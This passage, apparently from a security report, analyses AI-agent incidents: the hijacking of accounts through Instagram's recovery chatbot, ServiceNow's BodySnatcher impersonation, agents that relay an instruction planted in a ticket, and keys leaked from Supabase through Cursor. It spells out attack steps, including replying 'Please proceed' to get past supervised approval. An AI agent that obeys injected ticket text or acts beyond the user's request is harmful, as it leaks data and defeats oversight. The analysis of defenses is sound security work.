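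The Decoder dates the repair to the evening of Friday, May 29, but Meta told Nebraska that it discovered the problem two days later, on May 31. Meta wrote that it disabled the tool that same day and cancelled every outstanding link the faulty code had generated. Its spokesman Andy Stone announced on June 1 that the issue was resolved.

People were still reporting hijacked accounts on June 2, however, and members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the service behind it open. Meta later told Nebraska that it had taken the vulnerable code out of production, which contradicts that claim. Some of the late reports may have come from owners who had just noticed an earlier takeover, or from people alarmed by the resets Meta was forcing. Attackers could also have been using another weakness. Nobody outside Meta appears to have established what explains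 the late reports.

### A persuaded chatbot or a missing comparison

Most of the press described this as a case of persuasion. Experts told Reuters that people had persuaded the chatbot to reset credentials without verifying their identity, and classed the attack as prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the chatbot to human support staff, whom callers can also talk into handing over an account.

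Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had left the supplied address unverified. Stone told the New York Times that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the chatbot made a bad decision, Meta could train it to reject suspicious requests more often, filter what people type to it, or remove its ability to reset passwords. If a comparison in ordinary code failed, Meta needs to correct that code and doesn't have to change the model.

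The attackers' wording counts in Meta's favor. The message quoted by 404 Media politely asks to link a new address to a named account. It contains no hidden instruction or false order from a developer, and an honest owner who had lost her old email would type much the same thing. For that reason Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. A more suspicious model would not have helped much, because the owner's message and the thief's can be identical. The difference is whether the address matches the one on file, which a database lookup can check without any judgment. If the model made the comparison instead, it would have to see the registered address, and a stranger might then get it to reveal that address.

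Meta was probably right about where to make the repair, but its claim that the tool worked is harder to accept as a defense. High Touch Support took an address from an unidentified person and passed it to a system that could reset passwords, with only one comparison in between. When that comparison failed, anyone who asked could get into any account without a second factor. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Khaleej Times' Reuters reporter that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". He had not seen Meta's code, but his description is consistent with Meta's own. Meta also had a commercial reason to clear the agent of blame, because it had just introduced a similar product for businesses to use with their customers.

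Both versions describe a confused deputy, which is the chatbot in the press's version and the recovery system that issued the links in Meta's. In each, the software had permission to redirect an account's reset link and did so at the request of an anonymous person who had no such permission. In Meta's version, the cause was a failure of authentication, because the system treated an email address as proof of identity, as some business software has also done. Unlike the system that gave a logged-in employee everyone's salaries, Instagram's never established who was making the request, so even a perfect list of permissions would not have helped.

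The Next Web says a human agent would have verified the caller before changing the address. Goldin's comparison suggests that this overestimates human agents. The bigger difference may be volume. At its upper bound, Meta's count averages about 460 accounts a day over 44 days, which a caller would struggle to match by deceiving support staff one conversation at a time.

### Sending the link only to the owner

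A safer recovery tool would not accept a destination at all. In pseudocode, with invented function names:

```
# before: the person in the chat supplies the destination
start_recovery(username, email):
    send_reset_link(username, email)

# after: the server looks it up
start_recovery(username):
    for contact in registered_contacts(username):
        send_reset_link(username, contact)
```

The assistant can still find out what is wrong, explain the options and start the process, but it cannot choose who receives the link. A stranger who persuades the assistant, or even gains full control of its tool calls, can do no more than he could with the "forgot password" form. The server still has more authority than he does, but he can use that authority only to send the owner a message. Limiting how often the tool can run for one account would keep these messages from becoming a nuisance.

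Meta plans a slightly different repair. It told Nebraska that it would not relaunch the tool without making sure that the system checked a supplied address against existing account information before starting any reset. Like the second repair to the patient portal, this relies on a comparison, and Instagram's comparison had already failed once. If the assistant tells people that an address does not match, a stranger can also use it to test which addresses belong to an account, so the reply should be the same whether or not the address matches.

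Neither repair is enough if the assistant can also edit the list of registered contacts. According to press reports, the attacker first had the chatbot link a new address. If that step had added the address to the account, a comparison made a moment later would have found a match and approved the reset. The tool for adding contacts must therefore be unavailable to anyone who is not logged in, or the server must ignore new contacts for some time after they are added. The Decoder suggests that, before any such step, the site send a confirmation to the original address or a notification to a device it has already verified.

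### Owners who have lost the address

Sending a recovery link to the contact on file does not help the account owners who most need it. An owner whose registered address has closed never receives the link, and if a hijacker has replaced the contact details, the link goes to the hijacker.

A site can help many owners of hijacked accounts by accepting a replaced address for recovery for a limited time, such as thirty days. If the site also notifies the owner of the change at the old address, she can undo a takeover without having to convince anyone that the account is hers. The assistant's tool stays the same, but the server's list now includes recently removed contacts.

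When an owner has no working contact, old or new, someone has to weigh other evidence. The assistant could collect it and open a case, which a person would decide in a separate process. Before granting access, the site would notify every registered contact and wait several days so that the real owner could object. Evidence such as a familiar location or an automated identity check can justify opening a case, but it is a poor basis for deciding one. Engadget quotes Meta's statement of December 2025 that its systems had become better at recognizing familiar devices and locations, but an attacker can fake a location. The Decoder relays a report that some attackers used AI-generated video to pass an automated identity check.

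The table compares four grants to an assistant that is talking to someone who is not logged in.

| What the assistant may do | Owner with a working registered contact | Owner who has lost it | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the steps | Uses the ordinary form | Gets no help | Gains nothing |
| Send a link to a registered contact | Recovers the account | Gets no help | Gains nothing, unless he controls that contact |
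| The same, and open a case for review | Recovers the account | May recover it after a wait | May deceive the reviewer |
| Send a link to any address supplied | Recovers the account | Recovers it at once | Takes the account |

The flawed tool, in the bottom row, works best for an honest owner who has lost access to her email address. The design one row up would make her wait longer. A blogger quoted by Krebs on Security wrote that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, and users told 404 Media that they could not reach a human. A wait also gives a hijacker more time to sell a stolen username, which according to The Decoder can change hands within minutes. Instagram could block username changes while a case is open, which would rarely inconvenience a real owner. Locking the whole account, however, would let any stranger shut an owner out by opening a case.

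The overall burden of the slower route depends on how many locked-out people have no working contact, a number Meta has not given. Its figure of a 30% rise in recoveries does not separate these people from those who could have used an ordinary link. The permissions in the third row still seem right for a service of Instagram's size, provided the company pays for reviewers. Without reviewers, the third row would in practice allow no more than the second, and owners without a working contact would again be in the position the 2024 plaintiffs described.

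### After the shutdown

Meta put the accounts it had identified behind a mandatory security checkpoint, told their owners to reset their passwords, and promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. It shut down less than some headlines suggested. According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe, staff agreed to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". The wider support assistant stayed available through its other entry points.

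As of early October 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced that the recovery tool was back in service or that it had finished the promised repair. *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a September article in Sweden's Dagens PS, reports that the function will reach more countries, but this seems to repeat the plan Meta announced in March, before the attacks came to light.

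Meta notified regulators in Maine and Nebraska, and ClaimDepot lists Vermont as another recipient. According to the Maine entry, Meta offered victims no identity theft protection. No penalty, other regulatory action or lawsuit over the incident appears to have become public by early October. The 2024 complaint concerns the opposite failure and alleges that Meta gave hacked users no way to get their accounts back.

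## ServiceNow: an email address taken as proof of identity, and agents that call other agents

Instagram's recovery tool let strangers reset passwords by supplying an email address. ServiceNow's software had a similar flaw in 2025, which let outsiders give orders to AI agents with an email address. Companies handle internal work such as IT support on ServiceNow's online platform, where employees report faults, order laptops and ask for access to other systems. Each company has its own copy, called an instance, which may also hold personnel files and customer records.

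Aaron Costello, who led security research at AppOmni, reported two attacks on these agents. In one, which he named BodySnatcher, the platform accepted an anonymous user as an employee. In the other, the platform identified the employee correctly, but her agents followed an instruction someone else had written.

### How a chat message gets an employee's permissions

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches an employee's message to a workflow that a developer wrote in advance, such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. The company's newer AI agents, part of a product called Now Assist, use a language model to plan steps and choose tools, so they can handle requests for which no developer wrote a workflow.

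Employees can write to Virtual Agent from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The server then has no session identity for them, so it must establish that the message came from Slack or Teams and which employee wrote it. The connection between the two systems sends a secret, which works like a password, to prove where the message came from. The server can use account linking to identify the employee. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* describes how the platform automatically links a chat account to a ServiceNow account with the same email address. Virtual Agent treats the writer as an unauthenticated outsider until the accounts are linked, and then acts in the employee's context.

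This arrangement can be safe even though an email address is not a secret. The employee has already logged in to Slack, so her address comes from a system that has authenticated her. A stranger would need the connection's secret to send her address himself.

ServiceNow lost that protection when it added connections that let outside AI agents pass tasks to the agents on an instance. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow shipped these connections with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any instance where they were active. The connections also linked accounts by email address alone, with no second factor. Without a Slack login to verify the address, the sender could enter any employee's, and the server processed the rest of the conversation as that employee's. The false identity came from the outsider, not from the model as in the patient portal.

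### From an email address to an administrator's account

The false identity alone was of limited use. An attacker could write to a company's human support staff under an administrator's name and ask them to create an account for a contractor. But the connection sent every reply to an address fixed in its settings, so the attacker could not read or answer the staff's questions.

An AI agent could carry out the request without help from the staff. Costello found an internal workflow that would run any active agent the identified employee had permission to use. Customers had generally assumed that, outside testing, an agent could run only in a chat channel where they had switched on Now Assist. Every customer also had an example agent from ServiceNow, the Record Management agent, with a tool that could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and the roles assigned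 to them.

His demonstration went as follows:

1. The attacker sends a message with an administrator's email address, asking the agent to create a user account and give it the administrator role.
2. The agent prepares the account and asks for confirmation, because its tool runs in supervised mode, which requires human approval.
3. The attacker never sees this question. He waits eight to ten seconds and sends "Please proceed", again with the administrator's address.
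4. The agent creates the account, then asks for confirmation before assigning the role. The attacker sends the same reply.
5. He resets the new account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" process and logs in as an administrator.

The permission checks worked throughout, because administrators may create accounts and assign roles. The password reset also worked, because the new account's registered email address was the attacker's. Supervised mode failed because it asks the person in the conversation to approve each action, and the server had already accepted the attacker as that person.

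The agent was acting in a user's context, but it had the wrong user because the attacker had given someone else's email address. If he had given a junior employee's address, the agent would have had only that employee's permissions. The damage therefore depended on whose address he knew, and administrators' addresses are rarely hard to find.

Costello doubts that a company's single sign-on system, which makes employees log in through one central service, would have kept the attacker out at the last step. The attacker could have told the agent to enable direct login, or to create an interface that gave access to the data without any login.

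### Severity, versions and the fix

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. An attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything. ServiceNow supplied the entry and classed the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges. That category fits the Record Management agent well, since an example agent has little need to create administrators. But it leaves out the authentication failure that let the attacker in.

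AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later, on October 30. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company updated most of the instances it hosts that day and gave patches to customers who host their own. It announced the flaw publicly on January 12, 2026. AppOmni lists these versions:

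| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.1 and earlier, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's catalogue entry gives 5.0.26, not 5.0.24, as the first affected version of the AI agents component.

Nobody appears to have reported a real attack that used the flaw. ServiceNow said it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, and on January 14 the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the catalogue. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the platform processed an impostor's requests as the employee's own, and an investigator would have needed another way to tell them apart.

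ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the Record Management agent from customers' instances. AppOmni points out that customers may have built similar connections or equally powerful agents themselves. It recommends requiring a second factor when an account is linked, so that the secret and the email address are no longer enough. This requires both changing the setting and making the script that links the accounts carry out the check.

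### A ticket that an administrator's agent reads

A second factor would not have stopped Costello's other attack, which AppOmni published in 2025, before BodySnatcher became public. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarized IT support tickets to categorize them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets. He also created a low-privilege employee account that could file tickets but not read other people's.

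The employee begins the attack by filing ticket INC0000002. In its description, they instruct any agent reading it to copy the description of another ticket, INC0000001, into this one before doing anything else, and to find other agents if it can't do so alone. The employee has no permission to read INC0000001.

Later, the administrator has the first agent process the new ticket. The agent reads the description and follows the instruction, but it has no tool for updating tickets. A component called the Orchestrator looks for an agent that can help and finds the Record Management agent, which reads INC0000001 and copies its contents into INC0000002. The employee then opens his own ticket and reads the copied contents.

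ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni used more complex instructions to make an agent give an attacker's account the administrator role, and also had agents email the contents of records to an outside address. Copying the ticket is horizontal escalation, while gaining the administrator role is vertical escalation. AppOmni does not give success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the agents followed such instructions.

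### Whose permissions the second agent uses

By default, ServiceNow's agents run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that each component passes the identity it runs under to the next. In Costello's test, both agents ran as the administrator. The employee who wrote the instruction was not part of the conversation, so the platform never checked his permissions.

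The platform was correctly acting in the user's context, and the user was the administrator. If the employee had asked for INC0000001 himself, the platform would have refused. The administrator was entitled to read one ticket and edit the other, so the platform allowed every step.

The formal test from Siu and colleagues also misses this attack when applied to the administrator, because she has permission for both tickets. It detects the attack only if the ticket's author is treated as the user. To apply it that way, a system would have to identify whose text led to each action, a task the framework leaves to an idealized oracle. The framework's data isolation rule is easier to apply here, and would flag text moving from a ticket the employee may not read to one he may.

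The second agent contributed tools, not permissions. Whoever gave the categorizing agent only the tools to read and summarize tickets was following the principle of least privilege, but the ability to call other agents undid that restriction. If u is the person who started the conversation and T is the team of agents that can call one another, an instruction that reaches any agent in the team can lead to

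Actions(u, T) = Allowed(u) ∩ ⋃ Tools(a), for all a in T.

Allowed(u) is everything user u may do, and Tools(a) is everything agent a's tools can do. For an administrator, Allowed(u) covers almost the whole platform, so the team's tools set the practical limit. Adding one powerful agent to the team therefore makes every other agent in it more dangerous.

### What ServiceNow intended

Three default settings allowed the agents to work together. Both language models that customers could choose for these conversations supported calls between agents. Agents deployed to the same chat assistant automatically joined the same team. Publishing an agent made it discoverable, so the Orchestrator could find it and give it work. AppOmni says customers often did not realize their agents shared a team.

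ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behavior was intended, and it changed its documentation to explain the settings better. Costello also called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", though he found that alarming (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for attacks like this one, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about them.

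ServiceNow has a reasonable case for letting agents call each other under the user's own account. Without these calls, a request would fail whenever it needed a tool that the first agent lacked. Running the agents on a broader account would create a confused deputy for ordinary requests. The defaults are harder to defend. An administrator who wants a ticket categorized has not asked for it to be edited, yet the platform let the categorizing agent reach another agent that could edit it.

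### Settings that limit the damage

AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email. The administrator, who had only wanted a category, would then have seen a request to copy one ticket into another and could have refused it. This works only if she reads each request, and someone who approves dozens a day may stop reading them. A system property, which ServiceNow lists as off by default, makes supervised tools run without approval, and customers should leave it off.

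Another remedy is to put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. The categorizing agent then couldn't have called the Record Management agent. It might still have followed the hidden instruction, but only with the tools in its own team.

Customers can also restrict the account under which an agent runs. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes role filtering, which gives an agent only those of the user's roles that its builder has approved. If the builder leaves out the administrator role, an agent started by an administrator doesn't get that role and cannot make anyone else an administrator. By March 2026, ServiceNow required a list of approved roles for agents that run as the user, according to its *Define security controls for an AI agent*. An administrator with the right access can still override the requirement and allow every role,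 but ServiceNow advises against it.

However, role filtering might not have protected INC0000001. An agent that categorizes tickets needs a role that can read them, and that role may well cover every ticket in the company. The agent only needs permission to read the ticket the administrator has open and to set its category. With only those permissions, it could not read INC0000001 or copy its text.

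ServiceNow also lets a customer run an agent under a dedicated account, called an AI user, whose roles stay the same no matter who starts the agent. This account can have far fewer permissions than an administrator. But ServiceNow mainly suggests it for agents that need more permissions than the person starting them, and in that case it has the same risks as any other service account.

An AI user can restore permissions that role filtering removed earlier in a chain of agents. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes the order of the checks when a workflow calls an agent and the agent calls a tool. Filtering can only reduce the roles passed down the chain. But an agent that runs as an AI user receives all of that account's roles, as long as the caller has a role that is allowed to start the agent. A customer who creates a powerful AI user therefore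 needs to restrict which people and agents can start agents that run as that user.

### Which repair fits which error

In BodySnatcher the server identified the wrong person, while in the ticket attack it identified the right person but someone else had written the instruction. A precaution can therefore work against one attack but not the other.

| Precaution | Stranger accepted as an administrator | Administrator's agent follows an employee's ticket |
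|---|---|---|
| Second factor when linking an account | Stops the impersonation | No effect, because the administrator is genuine |
| Human approval of each action | No effect, because the impostor approves it | Works if the administrator notices |
| Separate teams of agents | No effect, because the attacker starts the powerful agent directly | Keeps the reading agent away from the powerful one |
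| No administrator role for the agent | Prevents it from creating an administrator | Prevents it from creating an administrator, but ticket text may still leak |

Limiting what the agent can do is the only precaution in the table that helps against both attacks. Both demonstrations used the Record Management agent, and a more limited agent would have done less damage regardless of who was instructing it.

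Authentication could still help with the ticket attack, because it identifies who filed INC0000002. The platform could in principle limit an agent that has read a ticket to actions that both the administrator and the ticket's author may take. That rule would have kept the agent out of INC0000001, but it would also block much ordinary support work, because employees often file tickets to ask for things they are not allowed to do themselves.

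## A database assistant holding an administrator's key

An assistant with no other agents to call can be attacked in much the same way as ServiceNow's. In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis set up a small customer-support system on Supabase, which hosts databases for websites and apps. Text in a support ticket led a developer's coding assistant to copy secret keys from a private table into the ticket, where the person who filed it could read them.

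The assistant was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude. It reached the database through Supabase's MCP server, a program that offers tools to models through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. One of these tools runs any database query the model writes.

### A rule for every row

The online shop described earlier protected its customers with code that stood between them and the database. Supabase's databases run on PostgreSQL, which can do that job itself. With row-level security, the database returns only the rows that the requester may see. A developer writes a rule for each table, called a policy, which might look like this (the function name is invented):

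```
create policy own_tickets on support_tickets
  using (customer_id = logged_in_customer());
```

PostgreSQL applies the condition as part of every query. If customer 512 asks for all the tickets in the table, she gets only her own. A separate condition can control which rows she may change. The database takes her identity from a token she receives at login.

Supabase depends on these policies more than most systems do, because a web page can query the database directly with a key that any visitor can copy. Supabase's *Securing your data* tells developers that this key is not secret and that they must pair it with row-level security.

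Some jobs, such as reporting the month's sales, need every user's rows. For these, Supabase supplies a second key, which belongs to a predefined role called service_role. Supabase gives this role an attribute that, according to PostgreSQL's documentation, always lets a role bypass row security. In *Understanding API Keys*, Supabase tells developers to use the key only on a private server. It also describes an arrangement with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to scan public projects for copies of the key left there by mistake.

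In the demonstration, the assistant used the administrator's key on the outsider's behalf. Nobody had left the key exposed, and the outsider never saw it or needed to.

### From a ticket to the private table

Pomerium, a vendor of access-control software, describes three parties with different rights to the database. Customers used a public form, under a role that could only create their own tickets and messages. Human support staff had a role that could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The developer's assistant had the service_role role.

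The outsider filed a ticket that included instructions for the coding assistant. The database stored the text like any other message. Later the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor ran a query, and the results, including the outsider's message, became part of the model's input. The model followed the instructions and wrote two queries. The first read a table called integration_tokens, which held keys to other services, and the second added the table's contents to the ticket as a new message. The outsider then opened his ticket and read the keys.

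Row-level security was working when he did so. He was entitled to read the messages in his own ticket, and one of them now contained the keys. A policy protects rows in a particular table, but it doesn't cover the data once an account that can read the table copies it elsewhere.

Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said remained "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both statements can be true, but enforcing the rules did not prevent the leak, because they exempted the assistant's account. *Why LLM Authorization is Hard*, a commentary from Oso, a company that sells authorization software, says the leak happened "without escalating the privileges of either the user or the MCP Agent". That is right about the developer and her assistant, whose accounts gained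 nothing. But it was privilege escalation for the outsider, who got the contents of a table that the database would have refused to show him.

No real company lost data in the demonstration. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, lists it as the "Supabase Incident" and recounts it as though a theft had occurred, but Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes it as a scenario the researchers imagined. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that there had been no reported case of customer data leaking through MCP. The company has an interest in saying so, and a victim might not have noticed, because the database would have recorded the theft as queries from an authorized account. Still, the later commentaries all draw on the demonstration, and none names a victim.

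### Whose permissions set the limit

In the demonstration, the keys leaked even though the assistant had no more power than its user, which is the limit developers are often told to set. Cursor's user was the developer, who had built the system and could have opened integration_tokens herself, so an assistant acting in her context could open it too.

The advice gives a different answer if the limit comes from the outsider. There is a good argument for that, because the developer asked only for a list of tickets and the request for the keys was his. As with the ServiceNow ticket, the confused-deputy test catches the attack only when the ticket's author counts as the user. But a designer who simply applies the author's permissions to the rest of the session will break the developer's request. Let d be the developer and w₁ to wₙ the authors of whatever the assistant has read so far. The assistant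 may then do only what all of them may do:

Limit = Allowed(d) ∩ Allowed(w₁) ∩ … ∩ Allowed(wₙ).

Suppose the two latest tickets come from customers 512 and 513. Once the assistant has read a message from customer 512, it can open only her tickets, so it can't open customer 513's. The rule that prevents the theft therefore also stops the assistant from completing the list of latest tickets.

A gentler version applies the author's rights only when the assistant puts data somewhere. Before each write, the system checks that everyone who can read the destination may also read the source:

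Readers(destination) ⊆ Readers(source).

The outsider can read the ticket but not integration_tokens, so the system refuses to copy data from integration_tokens into the ticket. The developer can still have the system list every ticket on her own screen. This restriction is close to the data isolation rule of Siu and colleagues.

It is hard to know the source of what the assistant writes, because a model can reword or encode what it has read. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that a tracking system has to follow text when it is reworded, when it influences the agent's decisions, and when the agent saves it to memory and uses it in a later session. They report that their tool, NeuroTaint, did this substantially better than an earlier system on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios. NeuroTaint works offline, so it would help someone investigate a leak but would not block the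 write. A cruder method is to assume that anything the assistant writes may contain anything it has read in the session. This requires no tracking of wording, but an assistant that had looked at the keys for a good reason could then not answer any ticket.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) focuses on instructions instead of data, proposing that every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user and not to injected content. That user must be the one who owns the session, since a customer who logs in to file a ticket is also authenticated. Even then, if a developer types "do whatever this customer needs", it's hard to say which of the resulting actions she has instructed.

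GitHub's MCP server has an option called Lockdown mode, which filters what an assistant reads from public projects without reducing the assistant's own permissions (GitHub, 2025). It checks whether the person who wrote a text has push access, meaning permission to change the project's code. If the person who wrote an issue (a bug report or request) lacks push access, the tool returns an error instead of the issue. The server also removes comments by people without push access from longer discussions.

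When a contributor proposed this filter, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it "interesting but crude", because it would probably remove many useful contributions. On a support desk, it would remove every customer's ticket. Docker's *CVE 2026 48529* describes how the check can also fail. A server with several users stored one user's view of a project and relied on it for the others, so Lockdown mode could pass an outsider's text to the model as trusted.

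### Potential and effective permissions

Oso distinguishes the permissions an assistant might need for some request, which are its potential permissions, from those it may use for the current one, which are its effective permissions. A database assistant may need an administrator's access to make backups. It doesn't need that access to list tickets. Oso's rule for narrowing one to the other is

Effective = Model ∩ User ∩ Task,

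where each term is a set of permissions: the model's, the user's, and those the task requires.

In the Supabase case, the first two terms don't usefully limit access, because both the assistant and the developer could read and change every table. Oso suggests that the assistant could have avoided the leak by taking on its user's permissions. That would have worked if a member of the support staff had asked for the tickets, but not for a developer with full access. The protection has to come entirely from the third term, the permissions the task requires. Listing tickets requires only permission to read two tables, support_tickets and support_messages.

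Oso concedes that the third term is the hard one, because software must first identify the task. For this request, the human support staff's role was already a fair match for the task. If Cursor had connected under that role, the query for the keys would have failed. The outsider might still have obtained other customers' tickets, because support staff can read all tickets and write replies. A role with read-only access to the two tables would have prevented that too.

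The table assumes that the outsider's text controls every query the assistant makes while it lists tickets.

| The assistant's access | Can it read the keys? | What the outsider can get through the database |
|---|---|---|
| service_role | Yes | Any table |
| All tables, read-only | Yes | Nothing |
| The support staff's role | No | Other customers' tickets |
| The two support tables, read-only | No | Nothing |
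| The ticket author's own | No | Nothing, but the developer sees only his tickets |

The developer of Tansive, an open-source tool for running agents, replayed the attack against permissions of this kind and reports that his tool blocked it. He was testing his own software on an attack he already knew. His result supports the idea that permissions can keep an agent out of a table, but it doesn't show that software can choose the right permissions for a request it hasn't handled before.

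Even a well-chosen set of permissions can't prevent the theft when a legitimate request needs the same access. Suppose the developer asks the assistant to find out why a customer's connection to another service keeps failing, and to reply to him. The assistant must read integration_tokens and post a message in the ticket, which are the two steps of the theft. The developer could limit the assistant to that customer's keys. Better still, she could give it a function that reports whether a key has expired without revealing the key.

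The permissions also have to be fixed before the model reads any tickets. If the model works out what the task requires after reading them, the outsider can influence its conclusion.

### Read-only access and a single project

Supabase's server has a read-only mode, in which queries run under a database account that cannot write. Willison points out that this removes the attacker's way of getting the data out, because the assistant can no longer add a message to the ticket. A developer who only wants to read tickets loses nothing by using this mode. But according to Supabase's description of the server, it also disables the tools that change the database's structure and deploy code, which are a large part of the reason to connect a coding assistant.

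The assistant can still read the keys, and it may have other ways to send them. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a support ticket caused Cursor to search a developer's files for a secret and then contact a web address. A read-only database would not prevent this. To be safe, a developer would also have to disable web access or have Cursor ask before using it.

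The restriction also has to be set in the database's own permissions. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL was supposed to be read-only, but Datadog Security Labs found a vulnerability that let it run arbitrary database commands. Supabase's use of a read-only account is sounder, because the database rejects writes whatever the server sends.

Limiting the server to one project also takes little effort. Without that limit, it can reach every project in the developer's organization. But in the demonstration, the tickets and the keys were in the same database, so the limit would have made no difference. It would have helped in a similar demonstration by Invariant Labs, where the attacker's text was in a public GitHub project and the data worth stealing was in a private one. A developer on Supabase could get the same benefit by moving the keys to a separate project, but this would complicate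 the code wherever the application needs both tickets and keys.

The server applies neither restriction by default. In July 2026, its address with no settings added still gave an assistant write access to every project, although Supabase recommended both restrictions and its dashboard filled in the settings.

Supabase goes further in its main advice, which is never to connect an AI agent to production data, meaning the live database with real customers in it. A development copy with invented or disguised records contains no real keys to steal, but it also has no real tickets, so the developer in the demonstration could not have got her list from it. Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI assistants have no separate copy and work directly on the live database.

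### Lowering access after outside text

A session could begin with full access and lose most of it the first time a query returns something a customer wrote. At that point, the code around the model would switch the connection to an account that can only read the support tables, so any instructions in the customer's text would reach the model after it had lost administrator access. Nobody would have to judge whether a message is malicious or trace which sentence influenced the model.

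This method needs a complete list of the places where outsiders can write. The list is longer than it first appears, because a customer's display name or delivery note can contain instructions as easily as a ticket can. The method also interrupts ordinary work. A developer who has read a bug report and wants the assistant to fix the bug must open a new session and describe the problem in her own words. If the assistant wrote the description, it might copy the outsider's instructions into the new session. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* therefore requires that marks on untrusted text persist from one session to the next.

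Supabase recommends CaMeL, a design that avoids the interruption by using two models, but only to companies that run the whole system, including the model. One model plans the work and controls the tools, while the other reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Someone using Cursor can't rearrange it that way.

### Asking the developer first

Most programs that connect to MCP servers, including Cursor, can ask the user to approve each tool call, and Supabase advises people to leave this on. Unlike in BodySnatcher, the person approving would be the real developer. She would have good reason to refuse, because she asked for a list of tickets and would see a query for a table of secret keys.

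As with ServiceNow's supervised mode, this works only if she reads the requests. Supabase expects users to tire of reviewing them, and warns that the important part of a call may be off-screen. Warning the model isn't dependable either. Supabase's server wraps query results in an instruction not to follow any commands they contain, and the company says its measures of this kind reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

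Developers would probably judge approval prompts better if they saw fewer of them. The server could run queries on the two support tables without asking, and ask for approval before running any others. *Systematization of Knowledge* observes that no normal support workflow would read integration_tokens, so a developer listing tickets would rarely see a prompt, and a prompt naming that table would look strange to her.

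## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an assistant limited to the employee's own access

A developer who connects an assistant to Supabase has to choose which account it uses. Microsoft has already made that choice for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Copilot can open only what the employee using it can already open. Microsoft counts over 30 million paid Copilot licenses, equal to less than 7% of Microsoft 365 users, according to *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026).

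### How Copilot looks things up

Microsoft 365 includes Outlook for email, Teams for chat, OneDrive for an employee's own files, and SharePoint, where departments keep shared documents on internal websites. Software can fetch data from all of them through one interface, Microsoft Graph. When an employee asks Copilot for the latest news on a project, the sequence, as Microsoft describes it, is as follows:

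1. She types the question in Word, Teams or another app where she has signed in.
2. Copilot searches her emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph. The search runs under her identity and returns only items that she has permission to view.
3. Copilot adds what it found to her question and sends both to the language model.
4. The model writes an answer, and Copilot shows it to her in the app.

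The permission check happens in the second step, before the model receives anything, so the model can't reveal a file the check withheld, however the request is worded. Unlike in the patient portal, nothing the model writes can change whose permissions apply, because the identity comes from her login.

Copilot also uses a semantic index, which finds documents by their meaning instead of their exact words. An index of a whole company's documents could reveal their contents, but Microsoft says Copilot's searches of it are limited to what the user can access. If the company has encrypted a file, Copilot returns it only to someone with the right to view it. Microsoft revised its privacy guidance in August 2026 but kept the rule that Copilot is limited to the user's own access, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

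The formal condition from Siu and colleagues shows why this design has become the standard answer to privilege escalation. A confused-deputy attack needs a target that the agent may access and the user may not. When Copilot works for user u, however,

Reach(Copilot, u) ⊆ Allowed(u),

where Reach is everything Copilot can open and Allowed(u) is everything u can open. As long as Microsoft's code enforces this, no such target exists. The company can also reuse the permissions it has already set, as the shop could.

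But the formula doesn't cover whether Allowed(u) matches the access the company meant to give u, or who wrote the text that Copilot reads for u. The design can fail on either point even when every permission check works.

### Files that nobody had come across

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch from December 2026 that shows what can happen when permissions are too wide. In the sketch, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

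Brenda is fictional, but Copilot could give that answer if someone in human resources had saved the plan on a site open to all staff. John lists several ways companies share too much, including public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* points out that employees also keep permissions from previous roles. An employee may have forgotten that she can still open her old department's files, but Copilot's search will include them.

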